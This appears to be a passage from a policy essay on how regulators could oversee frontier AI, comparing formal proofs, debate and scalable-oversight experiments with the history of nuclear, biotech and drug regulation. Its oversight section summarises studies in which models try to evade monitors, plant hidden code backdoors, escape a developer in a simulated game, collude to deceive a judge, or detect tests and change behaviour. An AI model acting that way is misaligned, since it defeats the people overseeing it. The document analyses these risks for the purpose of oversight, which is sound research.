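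Even then, the claim can be hard to state correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of error does little damage, since no valid proof of a false statement will compile. A true statement that is weaker than it looks is more dangerous, because a reader may think the code proves more than it does.

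OpenAI's large release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 included 290 theorems with Lean code, and the same post estimates that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Some statements are also very long. To confirm what one AI-generated proof about finite groups proves, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

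Checking can also require equipment that the checker lacks. When Anthropic asked the same author to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A regulator without adequate computers of its own would have to rely on the developer for the equipment to check the developer's work.

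### Why "safe to release" is a different kind of claim

A developer can't give Lean a proof that its model is safe to release, because nobody has written that claim as a formal statement. Mathematicians have exact definitions of every term in the Riemann hypothesis. A formal definition of safety would have to cover what counts as harm, how people will use the model and what attackers might try. Much of that depends on facts about the world, which have to be established by evidence rather than proof.

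An agency could settle for proof of a narrower claim, such as that the model never produces any phrase on a list of forbidden instructions. The proof would be sound, but it would protect the public only as well as the list did, because the model could still give a user the same instructions in different words.

Researchers have proved useful properties of small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied experimental networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons in its inner layers and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. For some of these networks, they proved limits on the output across whole ranges of situations, for instance when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Frontier models are far larger, and their input can be any text.

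Regulators could still ask for formal proofs about the ordinary software around a model. A developer might prove that a program controlling access to the model's weights never releases them without two valid passwords. The proof would not rule out an employee giving a password away, so regulators would need other evidence about the staff.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some researchers have argued that checking a very capable AI is impossible in principle. The argument goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this in 1953, proving that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its results have a given property, unless all programs' results have that property or none do.

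Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). A perfect harm detector would always report correctly whether running any program would harm people. For any harmless program, someone could write a new program that runs it and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if the original one stops. The detector could therefore determine whether any harmless program stops, which would contradict Turing's theorem, so no perfect harm detector can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system that can run any program.

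This proof is correct, but it only rules out a method that works for all possible programs, and a regulator needs to assess one program at a time. It is easy to show that a program that only prints "hello" will stop, even though no method can determine whether every program stops. Con-leche is a more impressive example. It is a proof checker that comes with a proof that it is reliable, even though, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can sort all possible proof checkers into reliable and unreliable ones.

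A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output always stops, and in principle someone could test it on every possible input. But if it reads text in chunks from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs that are only 100 chunks long. The practical obstacle is the number of inputs, not Turing's theorem. The theorem matters more for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs, unless the system around it limits how long they run and what they can affect.

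The theorems do show that no agency can identify every safe system and every dangerous one. An agency that approves only systems it can prove safe, and makes no mistakes, will reject some safe ones. In the economic models, placing the burden of proof on the developer had a similar drawback, though for a different reason.

### The early experiments on debate

Outside mathematics, researchers have had to test whether honest arguments persuade judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about a story they had not read. In debates, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and revealed short quotations from it. In consultancies, a single adviser argued for an answer that was correct in half the cases. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

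In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had no help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that judges in the same study agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered their accuracy. An agency that hears only from the developer is in much the same position as a judge who hears from only one consultant.

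These experiments mainly tested judges who had less information than the debaters, and who could have answered the questions themselves if given the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks where the judge, a weaker AI model, could see everything the debaters could. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was greater capability. Debate may therefore help a regulator that lacks documents more than it helps one that cannot understand them.

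In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, including its mistakes. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model. This was encouraging for developers who want to train models they cannot fully supervise. It is less useful to a regulator, which has to decide whether a finished model is acceptable and usually does not train it.

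### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances fall as its opponent becomes more capable. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. An overseer rated *d* points below its opponent has a 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) chance of winning. It wins half the time against an equal, about 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

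Engels and colleagues gave each AI model a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots. They also gave it separate ratings for how well it oversaw others and how well it evaded oversight in each of four games. They then calculated how likely oversight would be to succeed against a system 400 general points stronger:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
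| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

These figures are for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so a longer chain helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, and the overseer has a head start of 400 points. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, it wins half the time. If a third model is added halfway between them in ability, the overseer at each of the two steps is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of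 the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Without the head start, adding the third model would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

Debate did better mainly because stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while stronger judges made fewer mistakes. In the coding game, stronger models won more often, but only because they were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. They did not hide their backdoors any better. A regulator may therefore be able to choose a form of oversight in which the model's extra ability gives it less of an advantage.

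The percentages should carry little weight in policy. Engels and colleagues compare their aim with the safety targets of other industries, such as the American limit for nuclear reactors of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation, and a success rate of 52% is far below that standard. But the experiment measured what happens when a model is trying to evade oversight, and in practice a model may rarely try. The games were also artificial. In Wargames, another language model decided what happened, and it introduced the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12% of the games. A model that can describe a convincing escape in such a game may not be able to carry it out in the real world.

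### When judges trust the system they are checking

The most useful evidence on human judges comes from Recchia and colleagues, who told participants that an AI was usually but not always right. A regulator would often start from a similar belief about a frontier model.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants got 55% right before they consulted it and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% if they had always accepted its initial answers.

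Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Those cases matter most for a safety regulator, because approving a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Each of the 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. The AI was again right 75% of the time. The half who also received its suggestions for how to check its answer got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others. Online research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

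Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot did worse. Some of the benefit may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the chatbot. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and guesses between two options on the rest, for a score of 60%. If a chatbot is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, the person can score 80% by using it for the questions they don't know. This is better than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. The advantage disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person does.

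In 72 conversations in the first study, participants reached the right answer although the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they led it to contradict itself or pieced together the truth by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the AI simply switched to the right answer. Cross-examination can therefore work, but it would work less well against a model that could keep a false story consistent.

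Both studies used AI models from 2023 and participants who were not experts. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so a judge has fewer to catch but also more reason to trust the model when it is wrong. An official who specialises in the subject would probably start with more knowledge than the freelancers had, but that advantage will shrink as models improve.

### Judging work that has no answer key

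In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, but many of the questions that regulators face have no known answers, such as whether a developer's plan for reducing a risk is likely to work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. In the final test, AI models had to predict which proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs.

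The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would have agreed on 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost none of the models did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

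Models do much better when an experiment can answer the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, let them design experiments and learn from the results, and scored each attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). A regulator could therefore face a system that is superhuman at running experiments on AI but worse than the regulator's advisers at predicting which safety plans those advisers would value.

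TASTE measures agreement with human researchers. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever they were wrong, so the test could not identify a superhuman judge of safety research. A commenter on a LessWrong post about TASTE calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

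Before any discussion, the human researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgments that people felt strongly about. It reached 77% only when pairs with similar scores were also left out. An agency could copy the discussion stage, but it would have to decide the close cases too.

### From laboratory games to a public agency

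A public agency has several advantages over the judges in these experiments. Most of the judges had to pick an answer, while an agency can refuse permission until the developer provides better evidence. An agency can also demand internal documents, question the engineers who built the model and punish them for lying. None of the experiments tested those powers. The reading experiments came closest, because debaters could show judges real quotations from the hidden story, and the judges did fairly well.

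Agencies also have months instead of minutes, but Recchia and colleagues' second study suggests that extra time can only make people more confident. Time is more useful if the agency spends it running its own tests or getting facts the developer did not select.

Outside advice helps most when the advisers make different mistakes. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all believed the same persuasive report from the developer, the majority may be right only 70% of the time. An agency can reduce this problem by asking its advisers for written opinions before they see the developer's conclusion or one another's answers.

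In other respects, an agency is in a worse position than a judge in an experiment. The judge sees a representative set of questions, but a developer seeking an agency's approval decides when to apply and which arguments to make. Experimenters can also count the judge's mistakes afterwards. An agency that rejects a safe model may never find out, and one that approves a dangerous model may find out only after the model has done harm. The model might also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

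Debate experiments also include someone to argue the other side, which regulation often lacks. The developer has a large team and strong reasons to want approval, while the people at risk may not know that the agency is considering the case. A second AI model could act as the opponent, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. An agency that wanted the benefits of debate would have to pay capable people to look for flaws in the developer's case and give them access to the same evidence.

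## The record of nuclear regulation

American nuclear regulators had capable people looking for flaws almost from the start. The government had developed the technology itself, ran laboratories and employed reactor specialists, and a standing committee of outside experts reviewed applications for new plants. The expertise gap between regulators and the industry was small, yet within twenty years the regulatory agency had lost much of the public's trust.

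### An expert agency with two jobs

At first the government knew more than the industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. Walker recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (2000) that by 1953 companies were telling Congress they could make progress only if it eased the limits on technical data. A 1954 law eased those limits and told the AEC both to promote a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. Congress acted quickly, largely because officials feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union.

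The two jobs soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there safely. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway, since its rules let engineers settle open questions during construction. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the core melted, although nobody was hurt. The AEC had good advice and an institutional reason to discount it, though the accident doesn't prove that the committee's particular doubts were right.

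A boom in orders then overwhelmed the AEC's regulatory staff. Manufacturers sold 4 nuclear plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Companies were also designing reactors of 1,000 megawatts when they had experience only with units of 200 megawatts or less. General Electric sold the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963, and the AEC had issued permits for 38 larger plants before Oyster Creek began operating in 1969.

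The expert committee was the first to see that if the core of a large reactor melted, the fuel might break through the containment building, which would probably hold in a small reactor. The safety of large reactors therefore depended on an emergency system that would flood the core with water. The AEC had planned an experimental reactor to test such systems but diverted money from that work to the breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tried emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core.

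The tests cast doubt on the methods that experts used to predict what would happen, though they did not show that real cooling systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it, partly because it was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. When the news came out, the AEC held hearings that lasted 135 days and led to small but important changes in its rules. In Laffont and Tirole's model of capture, a firm rewards an agency for hiding what it has found, but the AEC's mission to promote nuclear power gave it enough motive to do so without a reward.

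Walker also credits the AEC's staff with imposing demanding requirements over the industry's protests. By the early 1970s, however, critics were comparing the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse, and Congress split it. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). A separate agency took over nuclear energy development.

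### Three Mile Island

The NRC was four years old when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

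President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, and traced their mistake to poor training, confusing controls and complacency at the company and the NRC. In 1977, the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that it could happen again with worse results, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

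The Kemeny Commission also found that the NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and neglected smaller, more likely failures. Separating regulation from the promotion of nuclear power had not fixed this. The NRC's experts understood the physics, but they had spent years studying less likely accidents. The commission thought the agency had so many rules that companies and officials mistook following them for being safe.

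After the accident, the NRC expanded a new programme of resident inspectors, who work at a plant every day. They can watch the operators and walk through the plant without notice. They must leave that plant after seven years so they do not grow too close to the company.

The Davis-Besse plant later showed the limits of this arrangement. NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency accepted a delay of several weeks, even though it had inspectors on the site and good reason to suspect a problem. In 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

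### Inspection by the industry itself

The utilities responded to the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' belief that one more serious accident, at any plant, could put them all out of business. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

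An INPO team, which includes staff on loan from other plants, spends about two weeks watching a plant at work, then gives the company a confidential report and a rating. INPO's president presented the ratings to a closed meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the people whose business it was endangering. A poor rating could be expensive as well as embarrassing, because the industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the ratings when it set premiums.

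These pressures were sometimes too weak. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, which could close a plant when persuasion failed.

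American reactors ran better afterwards. Their output rose from less than 60% of its potential in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. But output is an indirect measure of safety, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. Most utilities were regional monopolies that, unlike AI developers, did not compete for customers, so they could show each other their methods with little risk of losing business.

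### Fukushima and a dependent regulator

Japan's regulator lacked both the AEC's expertise and the NRC's independence. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission on the Fukushima disaster that interviewed more than 1,100 people. Its 2012 report called the disaster man-made and said the industry had captured its regulator. The main safety agency belonged to the economics ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated through the agency every few years, so few became specialists, and they relied on the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), for technical knowledge. According to the commission, this dependence let TEPCO in effect steer its regulator.

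In the 1990s, Japanese officials considered whether nuclear plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. They decided against it and asked the operators to write the justification. By 2006, both the regulator and TEPCO knew that a tsunami rising above ground level at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off the plant's power. TEPCO did not act, and the regulator did not order it to.

Officials knew about this danger five years in advance, so ignorance alone cannot explain the failure. Their dependence on TEPCO did make it harder to overrule the company. An inquiry into a disaster has the benefit of hindsight, and it can't show how often equally weak regulators escape one. In June 2012, about two weeks before the commission's report came out, the Diet passed a law creating a separate regulator, with a rule meant to stop its officials from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear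 power.

### Counting nuclear material

International inspectors have a narrower task than the NRC. They check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, not whether its reactors are safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out most of these inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it.

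The check works like an audit. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15, it should have 105 left. Inspectors count the containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. If they find only 104 kilograms, they must explain the missing kilogram. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

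Inspectors can check a sample of containers instead of opening every one, because a bomb requires a known minimum of material, which the IAEA assumes is about 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a store holds 100 containers and a country would have to empty 10 of them to get enough, inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty. Very large plants are harder to check. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1% equals 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb.

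Before 1991 this system had a much larger gap. Inspectors checked whether Iraq's declaration of its nuclear material was correct, but in practice they had little means of finding out whether it was complete. They regularly confirmed that all the declared material was there while Iraq was building a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at a site they already visited. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave it far wider access.

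The IAEA responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that remain long after the material has gone. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

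Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The results have been better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024) reports in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that only ten have ever built or acquired them, and that one of those, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Inspections are only part of the explanation, since alliances, export controls and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged countries.

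### Has the NRC been too cautious?

Many critics make the opposite complaint, that nuclear regulators have been so strict that they stifled a useful industry. President Trump adopted this view in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the NRC, which he says guards against remote risks while ignoring the harm of doing without nuclear power. He also objects that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so slow reviews bring in more fees.

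A regulator takes the blame for an accident but rarely for a plant that nobody built, so it has a reason to err on the side of delay. The US Atomic Energy Commission sometimes tightened its rules mainly to calm the public. In 1971 it proposed to cut permitted radioactive releases about a hundredfold, although most plants were already releasing less than 3% of what the existing limits allowed and most specialists thought the risk was small. Walker reports that the proposal left many critics unimpressed.

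The order also criticizes the model behind the NRC's radiation limits, which assumes that any dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. By a common estimate, a dose of one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. The model then implies 50 extra deaths if a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert. Those deaths would be almost impossible to detect among the cancers that occur anyway. A committee of the US National Academies judged the model reasonable in 2006. But direct evidence at these doses is weak, so the choice of limit depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

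The number of reactors is weaker evidence of overregulation than it appears. According to the order, the NRC authorised reactors that never entered service, so it was not the only obstacle. Utilities also stopped ordering plants in the late 1970s as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly. Strict regulation contributed to those costs, but we cannot tell how much from the number of reactors. Industry complaints are not a reliable measure of overregulation either, since utilities were already calling the licensing process a "Spanish Inquisition" in the 1960s, when the regulator was also responsible for promoting the industry.

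The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It called for staff cuts, though licensing teams could grow. It also directed the agency to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 23, 2026.

The NRC did not finish overhauling its rules in time. In July it published a 553-page proposal that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described as perhaps its most consequential licensing reform in a generation. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reported that in September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year".

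Several pieces were ready by the autumn. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the first major change to reactor rules under the order lets companies support their applications with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already tested. The Energy Department took over the old AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so the NRC will now rely on evidence from the side it separated from in 1974. Applicants must still explain how their plant differs from the one tested, and the NRC must still reach its own judgment.

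A second rule starts public hearings on disputed licences before staff finish their technical review. The NRC hopes to finish most cases in about a year, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that earlier hearings often took several years.

A rule announced on November 12 will also narrow the work of the expert committee that warned about large reactors in the 1960s. The committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This will save time on routine applications. But the danger the committee identified in the 1960s came from larger versions of familiar reactors, which an official looking for new designs could easily have passed over.

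Staffing may matter more than any of these rules. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 study by Congress's auditors, the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given it new powers in 2024 to hire directly and pay more, but two years later it had used neither and had only awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut another 196 full-time posts, according to FedScoop.

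Observers disagree about whether the NRC is still independent. Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, considers the agency's independence compromised, partly because it must now submit its rules to the White House for approval. Nieh disagrees and says the agency still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. The first licences issued under the new rules will be better evidence than either statement, but they may take years to judge because a weak review can go unnoticed until something breaks.

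### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear regulators had several advantages that AI regulators lack. Nuclear technology began inside the government, so officials started with the data and the specialists, whereas frontier AI began inside companies, which governments have to ask for both. Nuclear officials and engineers also shared a well-tested science. The results of the 1971 cooling tests were unexpected, but researchers could trace them to steam pressure. AI developers often cannot explain their models' behavior in a comparable way.

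Reactors also change slowly enough for a regulator to learn from accidents. The lessons of Three Mile Island applied to dozens of plants that went on running for decades. If METR's time horizons for AI systems keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold during an 18-month review. The closest nuclear parallel is the late 1960s, when the AEC approved large reactors before smaller ones had run and its reviews were least able to keep up.

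Nuclear power and frontier AI are more alike in how few sites there are to inspect. The 133 reactors counted in Trump's order stood at 81 plants, and only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a government could afford to station inspectors at all of them. But unlike a reactor, which stays where it was built, a model can be copied by anyone who obtains its weights.

The sharpest dispute is over whether AI has anything an inspector can count. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that it has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, and better algorithms reduce the need for them, whereas physics limits how far the plutonium in a bomb can be reduced. It also points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's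 position, while AI becomes useful gradually, which makes it harder to say what a treaty should forbid.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds some support for counting chips. In one of those works, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods early. Vermeer likewise thinks a nuclear-style regime could suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. The last two conditions would not hold if a dangerous model could run on ordinary computers.

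Even with a good count of chips, regulators would face the problem that inspectors had in Iraq, because a developer could account for every chip and still conceal what its most capable model can do. Uranium leaves particles that are very hard to clean away, but regulators know of no equally reliable trace of a dangerous ability in a model.

Hatz's main conclusion is that the nuclear analogy can be useful without being a close match. People can use it to describe rivalry and deterrence, learn from earlier failures and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. One of those failures is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the reviewed accounts, it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. If a plan would freeze the AI race while one country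 leads, other countries could reject it for a similar reason. The analogy can help people design a policy, but it is not evidence that the policy will work.

The works on domestic safety are more optimistic and borrow more directly from nuclear regulation. Several would require AI developers to show that their risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear companies must. A nuclear engineer can estimate such a risk from the failure rates of parts. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 emergencies, and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10,000. At Fukushima the failures were not independent, because the tsunami disabled most of the generators. AI developers have no comparable failure rates. Copies of the same model are also likely to share the same faults, so using one to check another may add much less safety than a second pump does.

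## The record of biotechnology and drug regulation

When biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, they had no failure rates from which to estimate the danger, and the US government largely let them judge it themselves. For drugs, the government instead made companies run experiments whose results officials could assess without knowing how the drug worked. Drug regulation is the strongest historical case of a regulator governing products it does not understand.

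### Asilomar and the first rules for gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that by the spring of 1974, Paul Berg, a Stanford biologist, and several colleagues worried that the technique might give harmful bacteria resistance to antibiotics or put cancer-causing genes into harmless ones. They published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments. In February 1975, a larger group met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where they recommended extending the pause and proposed safety rules that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk.

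Nearly everyone at Asilomar worked in the life sciences, so the people who judged the risk were also the people who wanted to do the research. They had reason to accept restraint, since they and their neighbours would be the first to suffer from an accident, and many feared that Congress would impose something harsher if they did nothing. They also gave up little by pausing, far less than an AI developer would today. The pause was temporary and covered a limited set of experiments, and there was hardly a biotechnology industry yet to lose sales.

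The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the proposals into official guidelines in June 1976, with help from an advisory committee of mainly scientists. The riskiest permitted experiments required sealed laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no federal approval in advance. Some evidence supported relaxing them. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

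The guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money, though private companies could follow them voluntarily. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. A treaty banning such weapons took effect a month after the conference, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further than NIH. Its mayor called a public hearing on the evening the federal guidelines came out, and a review board that included doctors and other residents then met twice a week through the autumn. Scientists explained their experiments to the board, which also held debates between supporters of competing safety rules, much as researchers now have AI models debate before a less expert judge. The board asked for regular inspections and a local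 biohazards committee, neither of which NIH required. The city council unanimously passed an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict local rules evidently did not drive the industry away. It is much harder to tell whether they prevented any accidents, because the original fears may have been exaggerated.

### The 1962 drug law

The FDA once had to act quickly to keep a drug off the market. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety, but American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment* notes that a company could start selling 60 days after filing if the agency did not object.

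Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that rule. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, reviewed the sedative after Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved it. Kelsey did not know that it caused birth defects. She thought the company's evidence of safety was poor, and each time she asked for more, the 60 days started again. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that it caused more than 10,000 worldwide. About 20,000 Americans had also taken it, because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs for loosely supervised testing.

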